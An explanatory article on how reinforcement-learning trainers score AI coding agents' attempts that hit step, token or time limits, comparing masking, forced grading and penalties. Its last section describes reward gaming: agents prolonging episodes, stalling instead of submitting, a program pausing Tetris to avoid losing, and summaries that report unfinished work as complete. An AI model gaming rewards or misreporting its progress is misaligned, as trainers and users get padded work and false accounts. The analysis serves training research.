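# Step limits and truncated trajectories in reinforcement learning for AI agents

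## How an agent's episodes become training updates

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Agentic reinforcement learning applies this to language models that take many steps, such as running commands, editing files or searching the web, before there is anything to score. An agent that never decides it has finished could continue indefinitely, so trainers limit steps, time, or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). An attempt that reaches the limit before the agent submits anything is called a truncated trajectory, and the trainer has to decide what the model should learn from it. This decision affects how agents learn to behave near the limit, and published results conflict on which rule works best.

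### The loop of outputs and replies

In older reinforcement learning on language models, the model received one prompt, wrote one response and got one score, as Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. An agent instead acts repeatedly, and each action can change what it sees next. For example, a coding agent might run a test file. The environment (here a computer with the project's code on it) returns the printout, which is added to the context, the text the model reads before it produces its next output. One model output and the environment's reply together make a step, or turn.

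The full record of an attempt is its trajectory, or rollout. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a compact notation for it:

$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T)$$

Here $o_0$ is the task description, $a_t$ is the model's output at step $t$, and $o_{t+1}$ is what the environment returns. A single reward $R(\tau)$ arrives at the end.

For coding tasks, the reward usually comes from running tests. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave a submitted patch (a set of changes to the source code) a reward of 1 if it passed the task's tests and 0 otherwise. To submit, the agent had to run a particular shell command that declared the task complete and printed the patch. A separate tool wrote the patch to a file without submitting it, so an agent could save a correct patch and then run out of steps before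 submitting it.

### From a reward to a change in the model

The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\theta$ is its weights. It assigns a probability to each possible next action given the history $h_t$. The goal of training is to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$. This can't be done by differentiating the test suite, because there is no formula for how a small change in the weights would alter the number of passing tests.

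Policy-gradient methods get around this by working with the probability of the trajectory. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, write that probability as a product of two sorts of factor, one for what the model does and one for what the environment returns:

$$P_\theta(\tau) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \; \prod_t P_{\text{env}}(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Taking the logarithm turns the products into sums. The environment's factors do not contain $\theta$, so they vanish when one differentiates with respect to the weights, and the gradient reduces to

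$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,(R(\tau) - b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

This is REINFORCE, one of the earliest policy-gradient algorithms. The quantity $b$ is a baseline against which the reward is compared, and $R(\tau) - b$ is the advantage. The update makes the actions in the trajectory more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Subtracting $b$ makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average, as long as $b$ does not depend on the actions taken in that attempt. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, failed attempts contribute nothing to the gradient. A positive baseline gives them a negative advantage, so the update makes their actions less likely.

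Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) takes its baseline from other attempts at the same task. The trainer samples a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ and computes, in the form that *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) uses,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation is optional, and Tang and colleagues leave it out. With 0/1 rewards, if a share $p$ of the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of $1-p$ before division and each failure has one of $-p$, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Division therefore doubles the advantages when half the group succeeds and multiplies them by about 3.3 when a tenth or nine tenths of it does. This gives extra weight to tasks that the agent nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

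A variant compares each attempt's reward with the mean reward of the other attempts in the group. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this variant to train on a mixture of coding, terminal and office tasks. Unlike the plain group mean, the mean of the others satisfies the condition on $b$ exactly. For a group of eight, though, the only effect of the change is to multiply every advantage by 8/7.

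Under any of these formulas, when all attempts in a group receive the same reward, their advantages are zero and the group provides no learning signal, even if every attempt was wrong. Such groups are common. Tang and colleagues compared two ways of giving the agent written hints during training. With the one that produced mixed results more often, 46.5% of groups contained both a success and a failure. The other 53.5% provided no learning signal from the reward.

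Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older of the two methods, uses a critic instead of GRPO's group mean. The critic is a second network that learns to predict the expected reward $V(s_t)$ from a given point in the trajectory, and the advantage becomes $R - V(s_t)$. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the critic is typically as large as the policy itself, and GRPO's designers dropped it for that reason. A critic's prediction can change from step to step, so late actions can have a different baseline from early ones. Without a critic, GRPO in its standard form gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. Tao and colleagues object that a failed attempt may contain many useful actions, and outcome-only training gives them the same negative advantage as the mistake that caused the failure. The objection also applies to an attempt that made eighty sensible steps and then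 reached the step limit.

PPO and GRPO also divide the current policy's probability for an action by its probability under the policy that generated the data, and they clip this ratio to limit how far a single batch can move the policy. The advantage determines whether the update makes the action more or less likely.

### What the loss leaves out

The derivation above already implies that tool outputs should not enter the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, since the environment's factors drop out of the gradient. Software does not respect this by itself. To compute the update, the trainer feeds the entire text of the trajectory through the model in one pass, which yields a probability at every position, including the positions of the tool outputs. Something has to remove those. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes the standard remedy, a mask that the software records during the attempt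 and stores alongside the tokens. With a multiplier $m_j$ for each token $x_j$, and leaving the clipping aside, the loss for one trajectory is

$$\mathcal{L} = -A \sum_j m_j \log \pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}),$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if the environment did.

Without the mask, the loss would also train the model to predict text it didn't write, and *Selective Rollout* reports large gradient spikes when the environment emits something unexpected. For agents that query databases, *ReToolSQL* (2026) warns that training on the returned rows would reward the model for memorizing the contents of particular databases. The masked tokens add no terms to the loss, but they stay in the context because later steps depend on what the tools returned.

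The trainer can also set the multiplier $m_j$ to zero for every token in a trajectory, which is called masking, or filtering, the trajectory. The trajectory then contributes nothing to the policy update, whatever its reward.

The way a trainer adds up losses determines how much a masked trajectory would have contributed to the update without masking. *Maco-RL* sums the loss over the tokens of each trajectory and then averages over the 256 trajectories in an update, so a long attempt contributes more terms than a short one. Tao and colleagues remove this effect of length by dividing each trajectory's sum by its number of model-written tokens. Attempts that reach a step or token limit tend to be long, so without masking, a small share of truncated trajectories can account for a much larger share of the update in *Maco-RL*.

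### Why training runs have limits

Trainers limit attempts by steps, tokens and wall-clock time, and most runs combine at least two. For its coding and terminal tasks, *Maco-RL* (Zhang and colleagues) allowed each attempt 150 steps, one hour and, in the first training stage, 128K response tokens in total. Tang and colleagues allowed 60 steps and a context of 64K tokens. Which limit an agent hits first depends on how it works. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on speeding up this kind of training, permits 300 steps of up to 1,024 generated tokens each but only 16,384 generated tokens in total, so an agent that generated the maximum at every step would reach the total limit after 16 steps.

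Memory is one reason for the limits. As a language model generates text, it keeps intermediate results for every earlier token in the KV cache, which grows with the length of the context. *WAR* (2026), a paper on scheduling agents' attempts across machines, notes that a single long request can grow to tens of gigabytes. The system must then run fewer attempts at once, or interrupt some and later recompute the discarded results.

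Another reason to limit attempts is to save compute. In synchronous training, the next update cannot start until every attempt in the batch has ended, so a few slow attempts can leave most of the hardware idle. *Maco-RL* addresses this in its coding and terminal environments. Once 80% of the attempts at a task have finished, the system terminates any remaining attempt that reaches 2,400 seconds. An attempt can therefore end 20 minutes before its nominal one-hour limit because other attempts at the same task finished quickly. Tang and colleagues kept their training budget short to save compute, since GRPO needs several attempts at every task.

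Limits also stop agents that are stuck. According to *Maco-RL*, office tasks rarely need prolonged interaction, and an agent that overruns its budget on them may be repeating tool calls or producing invalid outputs. But reaching the limit doesn't show whether an agent was stuck or two steps from a correct answer.

### Termination and truncation

Before language models became agents, reinforcement learning already had terms for how an episode ends. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a standard software interface for training environments, distinguishes termination from truncation. An episode terminates when the agent reaches a state that ends the task, such as a win or a loss. It is truncated when the experimenter stops it at a time limit, even though it could have continued.

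A car race illustrates the difference between termination and truncation. If the race really ends after a fixed number of laps, the best driver may cross the line at a speed that would cause a crash one corner later, because the driver never has to take that corner. If the final lap is only where the experimenter stopped watching, the driver should behave as though the race went on. The estimate of future reward is therefore zero after termination but not after truncation, where a trainer with a critic can use the critic's own prediction as the estimate. This is called bootstrapping, and *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tests it on simulated control tasks.

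A language-model agent's trajectory terminates, and counts as complete, when the agent submits a patch or gives a final answer, whether the work is right or wrong. Tang and colleagues count a trajectory as truncated if it exceeds the step limit or the context limit, and they count a submission on the last allowed step as complete. The cutoff can be arbitrary. They trained with a limit of 60 steps and evaluated with 150, so an attempt recorded as truncated in training might well have ended in a submission under the evaluation limit.

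A crash, such as a container failing to start or a service going down, ends an attempt for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability, and *Maco-RL* excludes such attempts from both the baseline and the gradient. A limit instead interrupts an agent that was working on the task, and that work may have been good. *SWE-Master* (2026), which describes the training of a software-engineering agent, checked the patches left by truncated trajectories and found that about 24.3% resolved the issue, although the agent had never submitted them.

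### Three rules and one example

A trainer faced with a truncated trajectory has three basic options.

The trainer can score a truncated trajectory by running the tests on whatever the agent had produced when it reached the limit. *SWE-Master* does this and calls it forced submission. *Maco-RL* does the same for coding and terminal tasks, but gives the attempt 80% of the reward that the same work would have received in a completed trajectory.

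The trainer can count a truncated episode as a failure and give it a reward of zero, whatever state the agent's work is in. *Maco-RL* applies this rule to the office tasks in its training run.

The trainer can also mask a truncated trajectory, leaving it out of the policy update. *VSearcher* (2026) trains an agent to search the web with text and images. It uses trajectories that exceed a limit on length, tool calls or time only to compute the advantages of the other trajectories.

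We can compare these rules using one example. A coding agent similar to Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) works on a single task with a limit of 100 steps. The trainer samples eight attempts. A patch that passes the tests gets a reward of 1, and one that fails gets 0.

| Attempt | How it ended | Patch at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | The agent submitted | Passes the tests |
| 4, 5 | The agent submitted | Fails the tests |
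| 6 | Truncated at step 100 | Passes the tests |
| 7, 8 | Truncated at step 100 | Fails the tests |

The first five attempts receive rewards of 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 under every rule. Attempt 6 is harder to score because its patch is as good as those of attempts 1 to 3, but the agent did not submit it, and it is unclear from the record whether the agent knew the patch worked. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's mean, so the values the trainer assigns to attempts 6, 7 and 8 also change the advantages of the five completed attempts, unless the trainer excludes the truncated attempts from the mean.

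## Setting the limit and recording why each episode ended

The number of truncated trajectories depends first on the step limit, and the best guide for setting it is how long successful and failed attempts take. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026) is a public dataset of 258,134 attempts at coding tasks by Qwen3-Coder-480B, with a limit of 100 steps. The tasks come from three collections, and in each, failed attempts took longer on average than successful ones.

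| Task collection | Attempts that passed the tests | Average steps, successes | Average steps, failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 63% | 55.7 | 65.6 |
| SWE-Smith | 60% | 48.3 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Rebench | 58% | 56.2 | 72.0 |

The failures took 18% to 28% more steps, so a limit will truncate failures more often than successes. Where to set the limit depends on the longest attempts, which the averages do not show. The averages also understate how long attempts would run, because an attempt that would have continued to step 160 counts as 100 under the 100-step limit. A trainer choosing a limit should therefore measure lengths under a much higher one.

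### Choosing a limit from attempt lengths

For each candidate limit $K$, the trainer can compute the share $s(K)$ of successful attempts that took more than $K$ steps and the share $f(K)$ of failed attempts that did. If a share $p$ of all attempts succeed when given enough steps, then the share of truncated attempts that would have succeeded is

$$q(K) = \frac{p\,s(K)}{p\,s(K) + (1-p)\,f(K)}.$$

About 60% of the attempts in Together AI's dataset passed. Suppose that, at the same success rate, a step limit truncates 10% of the attempts that would have succeeded and 30% of those that would have failed. Then $q = 0.06/(0.06+0.12)$, so a third of the truncated attempts would have succeeded, even though failures are three times as likely to be truncated.

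The successes that a limit removes are likely to be on hard tasks. When *SWE-Master* collected attempts from two stronger models to use as training examples, the share that resolved the issue fell as the number of turns rose, partly because the longer attempts were at harder tasks. Most of the resolved attempts took 20 to 60 turns, and dropping everything above 100 turns or 80K tokens removed only about 5% of them. But a limit can still remove every success on a particular task. If an agent solves a task once in eight attempts and needs 110 steps to do it, a limit of 100 can leave eight failures and no learning signal. Computing $s(K)$ separately for tasks with low success rates would reveal this.

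Suppose that attempt 3 in the running example submitted its passing patch at step 84. Under a limit of 80 steps, a trainer who counts truncated attempts as failures would give attempt 3 a reward of 0. The group mean would fall from 3/8 to 2/8, and attempt 3's advantage, before any division by the standard deviation, would fall from +0.625 to −0.25. The update would then make 80 steps of useful work less likely.

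The right limit can also change during training. The *SWE-Master* model averaged about 94 turns per attempt before reinforcement learning and 111 afterwards, when its attempts most often ended between 120 and 140 turns. A limit of 100 would have suited the first model much better than the second. Raising the evaluation limit from 25 to 150 turns improved the trained model's results, although the gains leveled off beyond 125. The agent received a count of its remaining steps, so it may have partly adapted to the limit. If trainers keep the limit fixed, the truncation rate may rise as the agent learns to check its work more thoroughly. If they also mask truncated trajectories, too low a limit can leave very little data to train on.

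Step and token limits need to be set together. The attempts Together AI collected averaged 41,398 tokens, or roughly 750 per step. At that rate, a 64K context fills at around step 85, so a limit of 100 steps has little effect. The longest 1% of attempts exceeded 91,150 tokens.

### What to record when an attempt ends

A reward of zero looks the same whether the agent submitted a bad patch, ran out of steps or lost its connection to the machine. The trainer therefore needs a separate record of why each attempt ended. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, attaches a reason to every outcome, distinguishing completed tasks from exhausted budgets, context overflows and execution failures. *SWE-Master* uses a more detailed list of reasons, and its reward also depends on why the attempt ended.

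| Stop reason | What happened | Does the agent's behavior affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent declared the task finished | Yes |
| Step limit | The agent used all its steps | Yes |
| Token limit | The text reached its maximum length | Yes, including through tool outputs it requests |
| Timeout | The attempt ran out of wall-clock time | Partly |
| Container failure | The agent's working environment failed to start or crashed | Usually not |
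| Server error | A service that the attempt relied on failed | Usually not |

Some training systems need extra log entries for why an episode ended. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) trains agents that act by writing Python code, and ends an attempt once four blocks of code have produced runtime errors. It also discards failed attempts whose context exceeds a million tokens and samples replacements, up to three per group. Neither rule applies during testing. If the log recorded both cases as ordinary failures, nobody could later tell how often the rules had applied. *Maco-RL*'s rule that ends slow attempts early once most of the others have finished needs its own entry for the same reason.

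### Infrastructure failures

Infrastructure failures are the clearest case for masking, because the agent usually didn't cause them. They can also be common. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit of attempts from early in the previous version's training, in which roughly 16% of the sampled attempts had at least one failure caused by the sandbox (the isolated environment in which the agent works) and not by the model. The developers learned from the audit why adjusting training settings hadn't been enough to improve the reward curve.

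A container that fails before the agent's first action leaves no model output to train on, but its zero reward can still distort the update. If one attempt in a group of eight crashes and three of the other seven succeed, the group mean is 3/8 when the crash counts as a failure and 3/7 when it is left out. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which trains agents on tasks in simulated apps, removes faulty attempts before it computes the mean and standard deviation. *ClawGym II* (2026) and *Maco-RL* do the same with explicit sandbox failures.

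Crashes in the middle of an attempt are harder to handle fairly, because longer attempts have more chances to crash. If the infrastructure fails at random in 0.1% of steps, it will interrupt about 4% of 40-step attempts and 14% of 150-step attempts. Masking all the interrupted attempts is still better than counting them as the agent's failures, but it leaves too few long attempts in the sample.

The agent can also cause a crash. *Explore More, Drift Less* notes that an agent free to run arbitrary code can produce every kind of failure that the infrastructure can, for instance by using up the memory. The researchers tried to distinguish the agent's crashes from the system's, but they know of no exact way to do so when the agent's code runs among the environment's processes. If the trainer masks a crash that the agent caused, the agent gets no penalty for it.

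A stop reason of "submitted" also doesn't guarantee a valid reward. In the KAT-Coder system, some remote sandbox settings made the test programs read the wrong values and return incorrect verdicts. An affected attempt could look normal in a log of stop reasons.

### Why timeouts are ambiguous

Either the agent's behavior or a slow machine can cause a timeout. Wall-clock time includes the time spent generating text, running commands and waiting for a busy server. An agent may run out of time because it repeatedly runs a full test suite when one test would do, but the same commands can also take much longer on an overloaded machine.

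Published systems classify timeouts in different ways, each of which will be wrong for some attempts. *SWE-Master* treats timeouts as budget exhaustion, alongside the step and token limits, and keeps the timed-out attempts in the update. *ClawGym II* lists execution timeouts among infrastructure failures unrelated to the policy.

More detailed logs would help show whether the agent or the machine caused a timeout. *SWE-Master* allows 5,400 seconds and 150 turns per attempt, or 36 seconds per turn if an attempt uses both in full. An attempt that times out at turn 40 has averaged 135 seconds per turn. If one command ran for an hour, the agent probably chose badly. If every command was slow, including ones that ran quickly in other attempts at the same task, the machine is the more likely cause. To distinguish these cases, the log must include separate timings for generation, commands and waiting,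 as well as the step and token counts at the timeout.

### Pausing attempts instead of ending them

The trainer cuts off some attempts only because the rest of the batch is ready for the next update. It can instead pause these attempts and resume them later. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics problems, where most responses are short but a few run close to the maximum length and hold up the rest.

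The system needs 256 responses for each update, eight for each of 32 problems, but requests 512. Once 256 have finished, it stops the others and saves their partial text. In the next iteration, it resumes the saved responses before starting new ones. Discarding the unfinished responses would have left mostly short ones in the training data.

With GRPO, this raised the number of tokens generated per second by 24% to 44%, depending on the model and dataset. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the gain was 8% to 11%, well below the minimum of 20% that the paper claims across algorithms. Accuracy mostly followed the same curve as in ordinary training and sometimes ended 7 to 8% higher.

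The cost is staleness: part of a resumed response comes from an older version of the model. Tokens carried over from interrupted responses made up about 40% of the tokens in later updates, although Zhou and colleagues never saw a response that needed more than five successive versions. PPO and GRPO can partly correct for this with the probability ratio

$$\rho_j = \frac{\pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})}{\pi_{v(j)}(x_j \mid x_{<j})},$$

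where $v(j)$ is the version of the model that wrote token $j$. The trainer has to store each token's probability when the model generates it.

This ratio corrects for how likely each token was given the text before it, but not for how the agent arrived at that text. An older version of a coding agent may have edited a file that the current version would have left alone, so every later step starts from a situation the current version would rarely create. *RTPO* (2026) argues that clipping each token's ratio is not enough to correct this drift in long tasks.

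Experimental results differ on how much staleness matters. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell for every algorithm tested when the number of updates per batch of attempts rose from 4 to 16. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) tested a much more extreme setting and found that a growing share of tokens fell outside the clipping range, which suppressed their contribution to the gradient. *T²PO* (2026), by contrast, found training largely stable at different levels of staleness on WebShop, a simulated online store. None of these experiments tested resumed attempts directly. A lag of up to five versions seems to have done little harm in mathematics, but the same may not be true for agents.

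Agents are also harder to pause than models solving mathematics problems, which can continue from the saved text alone. An agent may have changed files and started programs, so *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from failures during agent training, saves the state of the file system and the running processes with the text. Without all three, the agent would resume with a history that no longer matched its environment.

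*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a model for scientific work, was also trained with pausing and a correction for the older tokens. Each training batch included only completed trajectories.

Pausing does not raise the limits. Zhou and colleagues still stopped every response at 16,384 tokens, and an agent stuck in a loop will reach its step limit however often the system pauses it. If there is also a wall-clock limit, its clock has to stop during the pause.

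### Summarizing the context to keep going

Context compaction shortens an agent's history so that the agent can continue after it runs out of context. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) made compaction part of training, so the agent learned to write summaries as well as do the task.

The agents had a context of 64K or 80K tokens, depending on the model. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remained, the system prompted the agent to summarize its work so far. The agent then continued in a new context containing the system prompt, the summary and its two most recent steps in full. It could do this up to three times, for a total of about four times the context length.

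The summary and the work around it received the same final reward, with no separate score for the summary's quality, even though a poor summary can make a good attempt fail. When Li and colleagues kept the same agent but changed the model that wrote its summaries, the success rate on coding tasks ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

They used PPO with one attempt per task, to avoid waiting for the slowest attempt in a group. They averaged the loss over all generated tokens, because weighting segments equally would have given a short summary as much weight as a long stretch of work. Every segment receives the final reward, so a simple advantage calculation would treat the first segment as though the task had finished right after it. To correct this, they multiplied each segment's advantages by $(\gamma\lambda)^N$, where $N$ is the number of trained tokens in later segments and $\gamma\lambda$, the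 product of PPO's two discount parameters, is slightly below 1. The result approximates the calculation for an uninterrupted trajectory.

The table gives success rates for GLM-4.5-Air, the larger of the two models, on 200 GitHub issues from SWE-bench Verified and on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each figure is the average of three evaluation runs.

| Training | Compaction during evaluation | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
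|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | No | 57.8% | 18.0% |
| Starting model | Yes | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| RL without compaction | No | 58.3% | 20.2% |
| RL without compaction | Yes | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| RL with compaction, summaries left out of the loss | Yes | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| RL with compaction, summaries included | Yes | 66.4% | 26.2% |

Training with compaction helped on both benchmarks. The benefit of training the summaries themselves is less certain on SWE-bench Verified, where the 1.9-point difference is within the variation between runs. After ordinary training, the smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, fell from 52.5% to 48.2% on SWE-bench Verified when compaction was turned on during evaluation. The version trained with compaction reached 56.0%.

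The details of the loss made a large difference. Without token-level averaging, the larger model scored 60.0%, about the same as before training. *Beyond the Context Window*, by Lu, Sun and colleagues, describes an earlier method that also trains the agent on its own summaries but uses group-based advantages. That method scored 61.8% when Li and colleagues reimplemented it. Training without compaction in a 160K context gave 64.0% when evaluated with the same context length.

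However, compaction loses information. Li and colleagues found summaries that gave the wrong reason for a failed test, described temporary debugging changes as the final solution, or reported the task as complete too early. The trained agent also depends on compaction. Without it, the larger model scored 59.1%, close to the 58.3% from ordinary training. Training a critic also requires more compute.

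Hiding old tool outputs while keeping the agent's reasoning and actions saves context with less computation. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) reports that this is as efficient as having a language model write summaries. *SWE-Master* argues that discarding outputs suits coding poorly, because the agent may have to read the same files again.

With compaction, an attempt no longer ends the first time the agent fills its context, but other limits still apply. Li and colleagues allowed three compactions in both training and evaluation, and limited evaluation attempts to 250 turns. *ECHO* (2026), which rebuilds the context from selected earlier steps, allows five rebuilds of a 32K context, or up to 192K tokens in total. *ContextPilot* (2026) kept a limit of 100 steps when it reproduced Lu and colleagues' method.

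Relaxing the token limit can also make the step limit more important, because some attempts that would have run out of context may run out of steps instead. *SWE-Master* reports that adding summaries to an agent running GLM-4.7 raised the average attempt from 97.3 turns to 120.0, while the success rate barely changed.

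## How policies exploit a limit when truncated trajectories are scored

With any practical step limit, some attempts will reach it, and the reward they receive affects what the agent learns to do at much earlier steps. At each step, the agent can submit its work or continue. The rule for scoring truncated attempts changes the expected reward for continuing, and therefore which choice training favors.

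Suppose the agent's current work has probability $q$ of passing the tests. With rewards of 0 and 1, submitting it earns $q$ on average, so a scoring rule favors submitting when $q$ exceeds the expected reward for continuing. The policy doesn't have to plan or make this comparison itself, because training updates can move it toward the behavior with the higher expected reward. But it may never learn that behavior if the agent rarely tries it. An incentive is therefore only a prediction about training, and researchers have observed just some of the predicted behaviors.

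### Grading the work at the cutoff

In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), an episode ends when the agent signals it has finished or reaches the turn limit. Tests then check the state of the environment, so two attempts that leave the same files receive the same reward, even if the agent declared its work complete in only one of them.

Under this rule, submitting never earns more than continuing could. An agent with a finished patch can spend its remaining steps listing files and get the same reward, and an agent with an unfinished patch may improve it. In the running example, attempt 6 gets a reward of 1, which raises the group mean to 4/8. Attempts 1, 2, 3 and 6 then have an advantage of +0.5, before any division by the standard deviation, and the other four have −0.5. The update reinforces attempt 6, which never submitted, as much as the three successful submissions. If the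 agent came to submit less often during training, that would be drift rather than exploitation, because it gains nothing by not submitting, but it would still cause problems wherever only submitted work counts.

The rule also rewards luck. An agent that can't tell which of two edits is correct might keep switching between them. If one edit passes the tests, the agent has roughly an even chance of a reward of 1 at step 100, and when it gets the reward, training reinforces the switching along with the edit. DeepSWE's developers masked truncated attempts partly because of lucky patches like this. An agent that has to submit can also be lucky, but it chooses when to stop, so training can teach it, for example, to stop after a successful test run.

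*Maco-RL*'s 20% discount on truncated attempts gives the agent some reason to submit. If the current patch has a 60% chance of passing, continuing until truncation increases the expected reward only if it raises that chance above 75%. But an agent that can anticipate the limit can avoid the discount by submitting on the last step.

### Giving truncated attempts the same zero as failures

If truncation earns zero reward, an agent with any chance of success should submit before the limit. An agent with no chance gains nothing by submitting, because a wrong patch also earns zero. In the running example, the group mean is 3/8, so attempts 4 to 8 all have an advantage of −0.375, including attempt 6, whose patch was correct.

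A trainer that divides each attempt's loss by its length, as Tao and colleagues do, penalizes each token less in a long failure than in a short one, even when both receive the same reward. Suppose one attempt fails after 20 steps and another after 100, with similar numbers of tokens per step. Each token in the longer failure receives only a fifth of the negative weight that a token in the shorter one does. This weakens the penalty on aimless steps in longer failures, so failed attempts could grow longer even though length earns no reward.

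*DPEPO* (2026), which trains agents to explore several environments in parallel, counts exceeding the context limit as a failure. The paper argues that this discourages excessive exploration, because exploring more environments fills the context faster. The amount of exploration stayed stable during training of a 1.5B-parameter model, but another part of the reward penalized redundant exploration, so the result doesn't show how much the limit contributed.

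### Making a wrong submission worse than truncation

Some trainers may want to discourage careless submissions by giving wrong ones a negative reward, $-d$. If truncation still earns zero, submitting pays only when

$$q - (1-q)\,d > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when } q > \frac{d}{1+d}.$$

With $d = 1$, an agent whose patch has a 40% chance of passing does better by running until it hits the limit. Masking truncated attempts can create a similar incentive, because they then carry no penalty.

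A game-playing program from 2013 is an old example of avoiding a loss by never finishing. Tom Murphy built a system for Nintendo games in which one program inferred what counted as winning from a person's play, and another searched for the button presses that did best by that measure. According to *Tetris*, an article on the humor site Cracked, the system paused Tetris just before the blocks reached the top of the screen, so the game couldn't be lost while it stayed paused. Murphy's system did not train a policy, so the case is weak evidence of how often training would produce such behavior. But the incentive is the same, because an unfinished episode scores better when every way of finishing scores badly.

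### Penalizing truncation

A trainer who wants agents to finish can give truncated attempts a reward of $-c$. On the last step, the agent can submit and earn $q$ on average, or be truncated and earn $-c$. Since $q$ can't be negative, submitting is better even if the patch is certain to fail.

The penalty can also make the agent submit too early. Let $s$ be the probability that continuing leads to a successful submission, and $u$ the probability that it leads to truncation. Submitting immediately is better when

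$$q > s - c\,u.$$

Suppose the current patch has a 10% chance of passing, so submitting it is worth 0.1. If the agent continues, it has a 30% chance of submitting a correct patch, a 60% chance of being truncated and a 10% chance of submitting a wrong patch. Without a truncation penalty, continuing is worth 0.3, so the agent should keep working. With a penalty of $c = 0.5$, continuing is worth $0.3 - 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0$, so the agent should submit the current patch. Submitting is better whenever $c$ exceeds one third.

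GRPO adds a further problem when every attempt in a group fails. Suppose five attempts submit wrong patches and three are truncated, again with $c = 0.5$. The group mean is −0.1875, so each wrong submission has an advantage of +0.1875, and the update makes it more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation raises this advantage to about 0.77 and cancels out $c$, so in such a group a penalty of 0.01 has the same effect as a penalty of 0.5.

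Two experiments without a truncation penalty show how agents can learn to cut their work short. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained agents to navigate between screens, with most of the reward depending on the final turn. Early in one run, the reward rose quickly while the average output length fell sharply. The agent had learned to exploit a loophole rather than which buttons to click, and this stopped when the researchers reduced the variety of available actions. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), a bonus tied to the number of rounds lowered the success rate at the end of training by 8 points, and agents often acted before they had seen the relevant evidence.

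### Rewards that grow with steps

A reward for every step encourages the agent to prolong the episode. If each step earns 0.01 and the limit is 100 steps, an agent that submits at step 40 gives up 0.6, even if it had no useful work left to do. It can collect both the full step reward and the reward for its submission by waiting until the last step to submit.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* gives an older example, in which a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper earned rewards for moving forward and a bonus for staying upright. In one version of the experiment, the robot couldn't observe the remaining time and future rewards were not discounted. It learned to stay in place and collect the bonus. Hopping forward would have earned more, so this was partly a failure of training, but the bonus also rewarded the policy for standing still.

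### T1 and the number of tests passed

A reward for the number of tests passed creates a weaker incentive to stay. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a Linux terminal. When the agent finished or reached a limit, the system ran the task's tests and gave a reward of

$$r = \frac{P}{20},$$

where $P$ is the number of tests that passed. Under a pass/fail reward, unsuccessful attempts at hard tasks had all received zero, however much the agent had achieved. Yang and colleagues chose the number of passing tests over the percentage so that passing 10 of 20 tests on a long task would earn more than passing 2 of 4 on a short one. The median task had four tests, so a complete solution to it earned 0.2.

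Under this reward, continuing raises the agent's expected reward whenever it is more likely to fix a failing test than to break a passing one. There is no step penalty or discount, so a test that the agent passes at turn 80 counts as much as one it passes at turn 8. Once every test passes, extra steps add no reward, as they would under a per-step reward. But the agent can't see the tests, so it can't be sure when they all pass.

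Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can encourage an agent to prolong its attempts just to pass more tests. In experiments with a 27B model, they saw uncontrolled growth in the number of turns. They tried several forms of length shaping, which adjusts the training signal according to an attempt's length. An additive length penalty, which is meant to discourage long attempts, instead led to unbounded growth beyond 50 turns.

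Yang and colleagues left length shaping off for the 122B model because they didn't see the same runaway growth. The average attempt grew from 10.4 turns to about 20.7, then leveled off after training step 60. The average reward rose from 0.25 to about 0.345, or from five passing tests to roughly seven. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which they kept out of training, the success rate rose from 49.4% before reinforcement learning to 61.8% at step 70 and 64.0% at step 110. If the agent had mainly been padding its attempts, we would expect turns to keep rising without this improvement.

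The system also canceled the slowest attempts in each batch, including 48 of 561 in one step. Training couldn't reinforce these attempts, even if they would have earned high rewards, and this may have helped limit the growth.

The 27B results are harder to interpret. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026), from an overlapping team, describes a 27B run in which attempts grew from about 20 turns to more than 30 while the average reward rose from about 0.11 to above 0.14. The paper treats this growth as productive because the agent passed more tests. It is unclear whether Yang and colleagues were referring to this run when they described uncontrolled growth.

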